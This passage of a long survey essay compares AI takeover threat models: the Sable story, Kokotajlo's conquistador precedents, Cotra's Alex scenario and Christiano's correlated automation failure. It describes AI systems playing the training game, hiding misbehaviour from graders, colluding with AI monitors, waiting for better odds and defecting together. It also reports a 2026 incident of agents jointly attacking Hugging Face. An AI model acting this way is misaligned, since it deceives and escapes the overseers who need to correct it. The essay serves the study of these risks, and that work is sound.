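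MIRI also says little about a period in which people use AIs nearly as capable as the attacker for defence. It expects AI to pass quickly through the human range, and cites Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year. Chess programs took about two decades to get from strong amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997. If AI's general abilities improved as slowly as chess programs did, the nation of scientists would arrive in a world that had already adapted to machines almost as capable, and the comparison with an 11th-century army would fail.

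### The computing in Yudkowsky and Soares's story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, tells a story about a single AI called Sable that destroys humanity. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by a team that adapted the story for video, quotes the story's main numbers. Sable runs for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, and each GPU produces a hundred units of thought a second, for a total of over a trillion units. If each unit were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to get through them.

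On those figures, each GPU runs Sable at 30 times the speed of human thought, so 200,000 of them match 6 million people thinking at once. That is about a fiftieth of Karnofsky's first population, and their daily thinking amounts to only about a tenth of the text that Denain and colleagues estimate GPT-5 was producing each day. So the quantity of Sable's thinking can't be what makes it dangerous.

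Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable other advantages. It has a lasting memory, it reasons in long strings of numbers that carry more information than words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on. They compare it to 200,000 brains that share their memories and whatever they learn, rather than to 200,000 people talking to each other. Multiplying the number of minds by their speed doesn't capture this difference, since 200,000 minds at 30 times human speed and one mind at 6 million times human speed both come to 6 million workers. Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. The story needs Sable's thinking to be much better than ordinary thinking, because mathematicians have worked on the problem since 1859 and 14,000 more years of ordinary thinking might not be enough to solve it.

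Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the scale they depict is the smallest that would work. It is also only the scale at which the plot begins. Sable later tampers with a smaller model that its developer makes from it, and builds specialised versions of itself. AI in Context considered Sable's special abilities plausible within a few years, but removed several of them for the video. The video's Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, as current models do, because the team thought that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. If the team is right, Sable's unusual design isn't essential, but the story still depends on an AI that can outwit everyone trying to stop it.

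*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that builds on AI 2027, involves unauthorised copies, like the escaped AI in Karnofsky's appendix. The copies begin to multiply without human oversight after developers release capable models for anyone to download. There are about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks. Most are trying to earn money, and only 3% of the first population, about 3,000 copies, aim at destruction. These copies make up for their small numbers partly by being hard to switch off, since no single company runs them.

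### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

There is some historical evidence that small forces can defeat large societies without being anything like superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, collected three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years he brought down the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

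Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains these conquests. Guns, steel and horses helped against the Aztecs and Incas, but the Spaniards were few, short of supplies and easy enough to kill, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He concludes that the invaders must also have been better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had done this sort of thing before.

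He argues from this that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances without godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion. It would only need to be somewhat better than its opponents, as the conquistadors were. He does not estimate how many copies this would take. His cases are evidence against the idea that an attacker must start with more power than everyone else combined. He admits that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

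Local allies weaken the claim that these were small forces. In his final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two sides may have been about equal in size. Pizarro ruled through a captive emperor and then through puppets, and won over some of the Inca generals. Kokotajlo describes these allies and says the conquests succeeded in large part through diplomacy. He suggests picturing an AI takeover as a war between humans and other humans whose AI advisers end up as the real rulers. In such a war, the number of AI copies would matter less than the number of people fighting on their side, knowingly or not.

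Disease is a more serious difficulty. One commenter on the post argued that historians mostly credit smallpox and other Old World diseases for the conquests in the Americas, and give much less credit to technology and strategy. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his successor. Two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro captured the winner, who was on his way back to the capital. The commenter also noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late 19th century.

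Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three history books, and he still held the same overall view in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. His best reply is the case of Afonso, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only ports and never tried to conquer the empires behind them. None of the three cases shows a small force taking over a whole society that disease had not damaged.

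Some conquistador expeditions failed, though Kokotajlo also says that there weren't many failures to set against the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four of them are known to have survived. The evidence that the Spaniards were more cunning is also biased. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards presented the conquest in their letters and memoirs as a just war and its victims as childlike, so they had reason to exaggerate both their own skill and their opponents' mistakes.

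The conquistadors' experience is the hardest part of the precedent to apply to AI. The Aztecs had never dealt with Europeans, whereas governments will probably have dealt with AI systems for years before any of them could attempt a takeover. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have practice at taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience. He gives no historical example of intelligence substituting for experience, because the people in all his cases were about equally intelligent.

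## Cotra's scenario: copies of one model doing most research

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published on Karnofsky's blog in 2022, imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to be a general-purpose scientist. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research. The scenario focuses on the job the AIs do, while Karnofsky, Amodei and MIRI describe a dangerous AI population by how large, fast or clever it is.

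Cotra thinks an AI takeover, by which she means a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems, is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, a training method that relies heavily on human feedback keeps working as models grow, and the companies make only basic efforts at safety. She adopted these assumptions to see where they led and didn't claim that they were all true.

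Cotra also assumes that the copies of Alex could together kill, enslave or subdue all of humanity if they were inclined to, whereas Karnofsky tried to show that AIs could defeat humanity. Most of her argument is about why the copies would become inclined to do so. She doesn't claim that a smaller number of copies would fail.

### Training in the laboratory

Magma wants Alex to do anything a scientist could do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at their computers. It then practises tasks such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice. Each attempt receives a reward, a number that often depends on what human reviewers think of the result, and training adjusts Alex to do more of what earned high rewards.

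The reviewers also penalise lying, theft and other harm. When they catch Alex doing something bad, Magma's engineers add similar situations to its training until it stops. Eventually Alex passes every safety test they can think of.

Cotra doubts that this would make Alex honest, because reviewers make mistakes and an honest answer sometimes scores worse than the answer they expect. In her example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex would score higher by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model able to do machine learning research would also understand that it was in training and know a lot about its graders. Cotra expects it to "play the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the graders and ignoring their wishes when that raises its score.

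This does limited harm in the laboratory, because Alex has no direct access to the internet and the engineers can shut it down or restore an earlier version.

### Deployment

Once Alex has passed its tests, Magma connects "huge numbers (e.g. hundreds of thousands or millions)" of copies to the internet. Cotra gives no more exact figure. As in Karnofsky's calculation, the number depends on how much computing the training took. For comparison, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory will reach hundreds of thousands within a year or two of 2026.

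Cotra writes that each copy can process information "many times faster than a human", and a footnote suggests a factor of about 100. The footnote starts from Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, which about ten A100s, the best chips available in 2021, could match. But the brain also seems to store about 10^14 bytes, which would take around 1,000 A100s to hold. Those chips have about 100 times the brain's computing power, so they could run a model of that size about 100 times faster than a brain.

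A million copies at 100 times human speed would equal 100 million human workers. By the same reasoning, they would need a billion A100s. If copies could share the chips that store the model, a million copies at human speed would need about 10 million A100s. Cotra doesn't say how many chips Magma has, so Magma may not be able to run her largest population at her highest speed.

Cotra says that Magma deploys the copies to "collectively automate science and technology R&D", and that people's understanding and control of the copies' work quickly diminish. She gives no percentage for the share of research that the copies do.

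As in Karnofsky's account, the copies' earnings and research quickly increase the number of copies. The copies also find ways to make themselves think better. Cotra expects this to pack decades of innovation into months. She estimates that it would take two to five years to go from millions of deployed copies to the technology for a galaxy-wide civilisation.

Magma's data centre soon contains what Cotra calls a "virtual civilization" with better science than ours. The company's researchers are like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge whether a particular factory should make more of some part this quarter, so they reward Alex based on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

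### When obeying stops paying

At first, Alex earns the most reward by giving people roughly what they want. Cotra argues that it can never earn the highest possible reward this way, because training works only if better results keep earning more reward. If Alex controlled its own rewards, it could set them to the maximum.

She describes the turning point in words. As the copies gain on humanity, their chance of success rises until an attempted takeover has a higher expected reward than continued obedience. Suppose a successful takeover is worth S to Alex, a failed one is worth L and obedience is worth B. If the chance of success is p, the attempt pays when

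p × S + (1 − p) × L > B

which means that p must be greater than (B − L) / (S − L). If success is worth 100, obedience 90 and failure 0, Alex needs odds better than 90%. If Magma punishes failure so harshly that it is worth −900, Alex needs odds better than 99%.

Harsher punishment therefore only delays an attempt, provided the copies' research keeps raising p. Cotra similarly thinks that if Magma caught Alex breaking its security rules early on and gave it a large negative reward, the punishment would mostly teach Alex to be patient and act only when nobody could punish it afterwards.

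The result doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward. If training had left it with other goals, it could probably also pursue those better without people deciding which copies to retrain or shut down. Cotra accepts that Alex might want to help people. But in the laboratory, a helpful Alex would behave the same way as an Alex with almost any other long-term goal, so the training would give Magma no particular reason to expect the helpful one.

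### Why research matters more than jobs

In Cotra's account, an AI population could be dangerous while most people still had jobs. AIs that answered all the world's customer service calls might do a large amount of paid work without gaining much power, because that work, unlike research, doesn't produce more AIs or better robots.

People can check a phone call by listening to it, but it's much harder to check a chip design that depends on a year's worth of discoveries other copies made last week. A human expert might need months to understand the design, and by then the copies would have moved on. As the AIs' share of research grows, people lose the knowledge they need to notice when something has gone wrong.

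Cotra's claim about speed suggests roughly what share of research she imagines AIs doing. Doing 20 years of research in one year means going 20 times faster. By the rule that limits fast thinkers who must wait for experiments, this is possible only if the steps that still go at the old pace used to take less than 5% of the time. Those steps include people's work as well as slow experiments, so the AIs would have to do at least 95% of what researchers do now, measured by the time it takes them. If people kept a tenth of the work and everything else had to wait for it, research could go at most ten times faster.

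In an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that for progress to become extremely fast, AIs would have to do most things, including most management, approval and review. She wanted AI companies to report how many of their software changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. That would be a better warning than the share of code written by AI, because engineers who still read all the code limit how fast a company can move, and some companies may have given up that review.

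### If the assumptions are wrong

Cotra said the exact story, in which Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run and then releases it into a world that AI has barely changed, was very unlikely. She thought it more likely that AI would advance slowly, with many specialised models that learned over years of use. In that case, the AIs' share of research would rise gradually and people would have longer to notice problems. But each handover might look like a small step from the last, and Cotra wasn't convinced that this version was much safer. She also left out the possibility that Alex escapes during training, which could let an attempt begin with far fewer copies.

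Using several models would probably raise the threshold. If three unrelated models each did a third of the research, none would have Alex's position, and each might expose the others. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra suggested training some models to predict signs of a takeover, such as what security cameras in data centres will show, and rewarding others for revealing plots. This works only if the models don't cooperate against people. She thought it would be hard to turn models almost as capable as Alex into reliable supervisors, and wasn't sure there would be time.

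Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, has proposed a more radical alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many narrow systems would do the work and none would be good at planning in general. AIs could then do all the research without any one being able to plan a coup, so their share of research would be a poor measure of the danger. Cotra thinks developers who scale up human feedback would end up with general planners, because general planning is so useful for research.

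Better safety work could also raise the threshold. If people could read a model's intentions from its internal workings, they could let it do more of the research before losing control. Stronger computer security would help too, by making it harder for a moderately capable model to tamper with its own rewards.

If companies stopped racing, they might build only models too weak to seize control, and use them to study safety or to work out how countries could agree to a ban. Cotra doubts this will happen because she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep going and pressure everyone else. Unlike the other assumptions, the one about training mainly concerns motive. A method that reliably produced honest models would make them less likely to overthrow people without reducing their power to do so.

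### Objections to the story

One reader accepted most of the argument but doubted that large technology companies would release a million copies of Alex into the world, because their executives were already terrified of lawsuits and bad publicity from much weaker models. This is a good objection to the essay as Cotra wrote it, but it matters less if a company uses the copies only for its own research. In the 2025 interview, she warned that such internal use could be dangerous by itself.

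Another reader asked why Alex would need to overpower humanity when taking control of Magma, or just the data centre that records its rewards, would be easier and less risky. Cotra answered a similar question by saying that AIs trying to escape human control would in effect be at war with humanity, because people could still destroy the data centres. The AIs would have to make sure that nobody could take back control. Like Karnofsky, she wasn't confident that they would go on to kill everyone. Still, the objection suggests that AIs might take over a company at a much smaller scale than they would need to defeat an army.

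Some critics doubt that training would produce these motives. A program trained to win at Go doesn't think about how to hack its computer, because that would waste effort it could use to play better. Cotra claims that once models can work out how to earn the most reward, training will favour those that do so over those that always behave well. The Go program is weak evidence against this, because understanding its makers never helps it win, whereas Alex would often score better by understanding its graders.

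Alex might also care only about the near term. Magma would probably prefer short tasks because it could finish training sooner, and a model that cared only about its current task would gain little from a plan that took years. But if Magma's engineers sometimes go back and change old rewards as a safety measure, even that model would have a reason to care who controls the records later.

### What would change Cotra's mind

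Cotra says she would mainly need to see a flaw in her argument to change her mind, but one kind of experiment would also shift her view. Researchers would show that a model can recognise something, such as the colour red, and design training that rewards it for using that ability. They would then correctly predict that it will do something else, such as approach purple objects. If they could do this many times in different areas, she would have more reason to believe that training might reliably fail to produce a reward-seeker. She doesn't expect many people to think this would be easy.

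Cotra thought she would learn little from other experiments on the models of 2022, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. She compared this to aliens who expect a human spaceship and experiment on mice to learn whether people are dangerous. Some readers saw this as a refusal to test the theory. She replied that she meant only that she couldn't think of realistic experiments on those models that would change her mind and that her critics would also accept as fair.

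That defence is weaker now than it was in 2022. In the 2025 interview, host Rob Wiblin said that models had become more aware of their situation, and that research had to some extent confirmed that training models not to misbehave can teach them to hide misbehaviour better. This supports part of Cotra's story and means researchers can now test more of it.

### From share of research to doing without people

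By 2025, Cotra was paying most attention to the automation of AI research. She told 80,000 Hours that once AIs had fully or almost fully automated it, the progress she would otherwise expect over 10, 20 or 30 years might take a year or two, or even six months. The AIs that began this process might not be very dangerous themselves, but they would quickly lead to systems that were. She thought people might have about 12 months to use the earlier systems for defence. On this view, AI would reach the scale at which it could overpower humanity some time after it automated AI research.

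How long the countdown lasts depends on how much the AIs speed up progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes research, based on interviews with AI researchers, in which estimates of the speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times. Twenty years of progress would take one year at the highest estimate, as in Cotra's faster cases, and ten years at the lowest, which would leave much more time to adapt.

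In 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed measuring automation by what would happen if people stopped working. Farm machines do an enormous amount of work, but if nobody operated them the harvest would fall to zero. AI could likewise work most of the research hours at a company and still get hopelessly stuck without people. By her definition, AI has fully automated AI research when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed.

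She describes three stages on the way. At adequacy, AIs could make at least some progress without people. At parity, removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people. At supremacy, the work would go faster without people. She thought AI research was already close to adequacy, and guessed that parity might follow within about a couple of years and supremacy within another year.

At parity, she wrote, "millions of researchers" would in effect be working on AI, compared with thousands today. This is her closest equivalent to the number of copies of Alex, though those copies worked on every science, not just AI. She thinks takeover would become "trivial" much later, when AIs no longer benefit from human help in producing chips, electricity and everything else they run on. She expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by then.

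Cotra doesn't say that AIs would have to wait that long. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she described a takeover that begins inside an AI company as it hands more and more of its work to AI agents, and spreads once governments and armed forces depend on them.

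## Christiano's point of no recovery from a correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like*, published three years before Cotra's essay on Alex, Christiano centred his account on dependence on AI rather than on a number of copies or a share of research. He was arguing against the familiar picture of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and soon outmatches everyone else.

Christiano described a world that keeps using AI in the ordinary way until AI runs much of the economy. He thought that if progress were much faster, the same basic problems would arise inside a single AI laboratory, without wide deployment.

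### How influence-seeking systems spread

Part I of the post argues that machine learning is good at goals people can measure quickly, because it works by trying many things and doing more of what works. For example, a police force can count reported crimes every week, but not unreported ones. An AI told to bring the count down might prevent crime, or it might discourage victims from reporting it. As such systems take over more decisions, human intentions matter less, and there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that something has gone wrong. Later writers on gradual disempowerment developed this idea of losing influence without an attack.

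Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why people wouldn't change course once they noticed the problem. Some of his answers apply to many other problems: companies compete, lobbyists block regulation, and for a long time people can reasonably disagree about whether the results are bad. He also thought the loss could become permanent because society might become unable to function without its AI systems and the systems might resist attempts to change them.

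Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training a model searches through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation will score well, because doing the job properly gets it more jobs. Scores alone can't distinguish it from a system that only wants to do the job.

Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce influence-seekers by default. He considered it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while its developers intend only a narrow range. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might settle on roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to earn a good score. Jan Kulveit,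 commenting on the post, suggested that influence-seeking might also take extra computation, in which case training models to use less would partly suppress it.

Once influence-seekers existed, they would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, the best way for a system to gain responsibility is to seem nice. Christiano compares efforts to find and suppress influence-seekers to immune systems. These efforts work only while the people searching understand something that the influence-seekers don't. When AI can outthink people, AIs have to do the searching, and those AIs may seek influence too.

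For a long time, influence-seeking systems would do useful work and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly; for example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop people from switching it off. People would fix these failures as they happened. Christiano worries that if they did this well, they might never see a medium-sized failure, and that governments might not pay for a proper solution without one.

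Eventually society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop doing what people want at about the same time. Before that point, a system that turned on people could expect them to shut it down and repair the damage. After it, a group of systems could expect to have more influence following a catastrophe than if they continued to behave. The systems themselves might not have changed, but people would depend on them more.

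Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first be impossible. A few systems go wrong and create conditions that other systems never encountered in training, so those fail too, and frightened people make mistakes. He calls this "going out with a bang". He also describes a version with no obvious destruction, in which military leaders give an order and their largely automated forces ignore it. The leaders panic and try to respond, but they have to rely on the same forces to do so.

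### What the threshold compares

For Christiano, society has passed the point of no recovery when, if its AI systems failed together, the loss would be larger than people could repair before it became fatal. The number of AI copies isn't part of this definition.

An invented example makes the relation easier to see. None of its numbers come from Christiano or his critics. Suppose that AI handles part of a city's food deliveries, and that

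- a is the share of deliveries that AI handles,
- m is the smallest share of normal deliveries on which the city can survive,
- T is the number of days its stocks will last,
- g is the share of normal deliveries that people could restore each day without AI.

When the AI fails, people still handle 1 − a. They restore enough deliveries in time if

1 − a + g × T ≥ m

so the largest share that AI can safely handle is 1 − m + g × T.

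Suppose the city needs 60% of its normal deliveries, has stocks for 20 days, and has enough retired drivers and dispatchers to restore one percentage point a day. AI can safely handle up to 60% of deliveries. If it handles 55% and fails, people start with 45% and reach 65% before the stocks run out. If it handles 70% and fails, people start with 30% and reach only 50% by then, so the city starves.

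| Situation | Deliveries people can restore in time | Largest share AI can safely handle |
|---|---|---|
| The city as described | 20% | 60% |
| Half the retired workers have died or forgotten the job | 10% | 50% |
| A war destroys half the stocks | 10% | 50% |
| The water supply fails too, and needs half the same workers | 10% | 50% |
| Half the workers and half the stocks are gone | 5% | 45% |
| Nobody remembers the job | 0% | 40% |

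If AI handles 55% of deliveries, the city is safe only in the first situation. It could therefore pass the point of no recovery without installing another machine, just because its older workers had died or forgotten their skills. Clarke compares this to farming, which arguably made human life worse but persisted, partly because it was so productive and partly because people had lost the skills of hunting and gathering.

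The war in the table is consistent with Christiano's guess that the catastrophe would come in a crisis. The water supply failure shows why he worries about systems failing together. The city could have coped with losing its food deliveries if its spare workers hadn't also been needed at the waterworks.

Large correlated failures have already happened, but people could still recover from them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but technicians knew how to repair the machines by hand, and most services returned within days.

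In the example, the AI simply stops working. Recovery in Christiano's sense is harder because people would also have to regain control from the systems that had failed. People are free to rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but he thinks that after this one they would face influence-seeking systems so sophisticated that people probably couldn't get rid of them. If those systems obstructed the repairs, people would restore less each day and the safe share would be smaller. A society might therefore survive an accidental failure of all its AI but not a deliberate one.

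Christiano treats this degree of dependence as sufficient for disaster if the systems fail together. He doesn't claim it is necessary, since he allows that with very fast progress the same kind of disaster could begin inside one laboratory.

### Whether AI would need an army

Christiano agreed with Shulman that AI systems would end up holding military power, but said that failure would presumably come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He worried that talk of robot armies would make unity look like a solution, when it would only buy time.

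Shulman accepted that a rogue AI could act earlier, since humanity isn't united. Christiano estimated that a robot takeover might follow within about a year of people losing their ability to steer society.

In Christiano's view, a country could pass the point of no recovery while its army was still entirely human, because the soldiers' food, fuel and orders might all come through automated systems. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that AI would need an army. She could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion, with humans doing most of any fighting.

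Ngo later lowered his confidence in the post because he found it too vague about what makes a failure unrecoverable. He asked whether AI systems would need to control armed forces or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. The example of the city suggests that infrastructure could be enough, but only where help couldn't arrive from outside. To say how close a real country is to the threshold, someone would have to estimate its stocks, spare workers and repair times, which Christiano doesn't do.

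Donald Hobson, another commenter, expected people to be slow to trust AI with important work, because they would need time to gather data and check its reliability, and would become warier after each major failure. If he is right, the spare workers would stay available longer. But in Part I, Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

### Ten bad employees for every person

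Christiano has since given some numbers, though not for the threshold itself. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, he imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion human-level AI systems "or something like that". He compared an AI that doesn't share its owner's aims to a bad employee, and said this world would have ten bad employees for every person. He expected some of them to be soldiers, because AI systems would run most of the militaries that mattered unless people were really careful.

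Filan asked why people couldn't take the work back from AI systems. Christiano answered that they might have nobody else who could do it nearly as efficiently. They might also be unsure whether things were going badly, and by the time they knew, the AI systems might have seized whatever people needed to replace them. He said it would be too late once people had created 100 billion AI workers.

In Christiano's view, 100 billion AIs would be more than enough to overpower humanity, which leaves open whether 10 billion or 1 billion would be safe. His ratio of ten AIs per person is also far above the roughly one per person that Karnofsky thought would be a grave threat. Christiano seems to be describing a world well past the threshold, to make it obvious that people could no longer change their minds.

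He also didn't expect much fighting. By default, he pictured a very rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible. He thought violence was more likely if people became very unhappy with the AI systems and tried to turn them all off.

Filan wondered why people wouldn't learn from smaller failures along the way. Christiano said they would, but the lessons might not help. Suppose people score an AI's work every week, and one week it gets a good score by fooling them. When they find out, they start to take into account how the work looks a month later. This fixes the problem they saw, and a longer period fixes the next one. Eventually the AI avoids any deception that people would discover within, say, three years, leaving only deceptions they would never discover or would discover after they had lost the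 power to change the scores. He expected many people to worry vaguely about a correlated failure without having anything clear to demand.

The change could also be quick. Christiano guessed that AI would take between one and five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. That is about as long as it takes to train an electrician, and few people would train for a job that was about to disappear. In the city, AI would be handling a growing share of deliveries just as the supply of spare workers ran out.

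He returned to the subject in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He described a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades, would fight any war, and do most of the work of catching AI systems that misbehave. He said that even his optimistic futures include a time when AI systems acting together could take over, but in those futures people don't let that time come until they have good reason to believe the systems wouldn't try.

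An audience member asked whether society had already passed that point, since a large fraction of humanity might die if the power grid failed. Christiano replied that it depends on which systems fail together. If every system trained with deep learning had turned on humanity at that moment, he thought people would probably have been fine, though he said this wasn't totally obvious. He was speaking in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his answer is a poor guide to the present.

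Christiano called the conclusions of his talk speculative and gave them a likelihood of "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. In the comments on the 2019 post, he had said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### How one defection could lead to many

Every estimate so far assumes that AI systems defect together, and Christiano's talk explains most fully how that might happen. In a world full of AI systems, one that misbehaves isn't usually a problem, because others will oppose it or report it. As long as a takeover is impossible, each system does best by behaving well. Once the systems could take over by acting together, they all have that opportunity at the same time, but each gains by joining only if it expects the others to join.

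Such a world could therefore settle into a state where every system behaves because it expects the others to crush any rebel, or one where every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel too. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup. A war might tip the world from obedience to rebellion by making it harder for people to notice and fix problems. A few strange events might convince some systems that people were losing control, and their reaction would make events stranger. Systems might also tell one another that it was time to rebel.

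How far a rebellion spreads can depend on tiny differences. Suppose that in a group of 100 AI systems, one will rebel alone, a second will rebel once it has seen one rebel, a third once it has seen two, and so on. A single rebellion then brings in all 100. If the second system were slightly more cautious and waited for two rebels, the first would get no followers and people would shut it down. The two groups are almost identical, so people couldn't tell from a long record of good behaviour which one they had. Sociologists use the same kind of model to explain why one crowd riots and another doesn't.

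Christiano adds that the easier a joint takeover becomes, the fewer rebels are needed to start one. Relying on AI for everything therefore reduces the coordination a rebellion needs, as well as increasing how much society could lose from it.

Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He meant to illustrate this by comparing the scenario to a coup by every world leader at once. Wei Dai suggested that influential systems might still prefer a catastrophe if they expected people to unite eventually and take their influence back, hoped to seize a lot of property in the chaos, or thought frightened people would give them more power to deal with the emergency.

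Dai's example of China's warlord era fits correlated defection from a shared cause, because the commanders were all responding to the weakness of the central government after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916. But they spent years fighting one another, which made it easier for a rival to reunite much of the country by force. AI systems that rebelled separately might also fight among themselves, and people might find allies on one side. Still, Christiano's catastrophe requires only that people can't restore order before the damage becomes permanent, whether or not the rebels cooperate.

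Ngo then narrowed his objection to whether the systems willing to cause a catastrophe could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He thought AI systems would probably reach that level eventually if nobody learned to give them the right aims. He was unsure because the outcome depended on whether attack is easier than defence, how many of the powerful systems were on humanity's side, and how willing the others were to gamble.

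One reviewer of the post argued that a system that wants to rebel has a reason to move before its rivals, even though moving early warns people. There should therefore be some premature rebellions that people could learn from. Christiano expects something similar if AI systems have small, local aims. A system that wants only to control its own computer for 30 seconds will do so as soon as it can, and people will see it. The risk is that the systems, like Cotra's Alex, learn from being punished to wait for a better chance.

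### Copies of one model and models from rival companies

Coordination is easiest to imagine among copies of one model, because they share the same flaws and may defect for the same reason without communicating. But their aims may conflict. If each copy is optimizing only for the score on its own task, one might score higher by reporting the others.

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Cotra, who had worked on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), described the attack in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act together without permission, but much weaker evidence about systems built by rival companies, because OpenAI made all the agents involved.

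Using models from rival developers can make a society much safer. Suppose that AI handles 90% of the city's food deliveries, split equally among three companies' models, and that people can still restore 20% in time. If one model fails, 70% of deliveries continue. If two fail, 40% continue and people can restore just enough. The city starves only if all three fail. If each model has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis and the failures are independent, all three fail in one crisis out of 1,000. If a shared flaw makes them always fail together, all three fail in one crisis out of 10.

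Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, studied a question closely related to how independent the failures would be. Developers hope to stay safe by combining several alignment techniques, so that if one fails, another will catch the problem. Dung and Mai point out that if ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. If every technique fails whenever any of the others does, the chance is still 10% and the extra nine add no protection.

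Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The three cheapest techniques use feedback from people, use feedback from AI, or have a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They fit easily into the way companies already train their models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai were more hopeful about combining two others. In one, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In the other, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. If the two can be used together, they would avoid almost all the weaknesses on the list.

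If rival companies all choose the cheapest techniques, their models may well have the same flaws, even though the companies never share a model. Dung and Mai didn't study rival companies. They reasoned about a sample of techniques without running new experiments, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. But it weakens the assumption that three suppliers provide three independent chances of safety.

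Companies may also use AI systems to check other AI systems. Dung and Mai warn that these systems might collude in both AI feedback and debate. A debate helps the judge only if each side tries to expose the other's mistakes. Christiano expects people to rely on AI systems to catch others that defect, but both kinds of system may come from the same few developers.

Shared flaws don't amount to a shared plan, because two companies could both fail to give their models the right aims and end up with models with quite different aims. This is the best argument for the view that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, a possibility Karnofsky rules out by assuming that the systems coordinate. Rival systems could compete for the same resources, and some might do better by siding with people. They could also agree to divide what people now control, and Ngo's comparison between companies and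 countries suggests that such agreements would become easier as the systems grew more powerful.

Shulman could imagine a mixed result, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI and robot army. Each country would have its own point of no recovery. He doubted that many countries would stay between keeping and losing control for long. People whose AI was fairly trustworthy would use it to build better AI and repair earlier damage, while people who could no longer reverse the changes would lose nearly all control over the future.

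## Gradual disempowerment: loss of human influence without an attack

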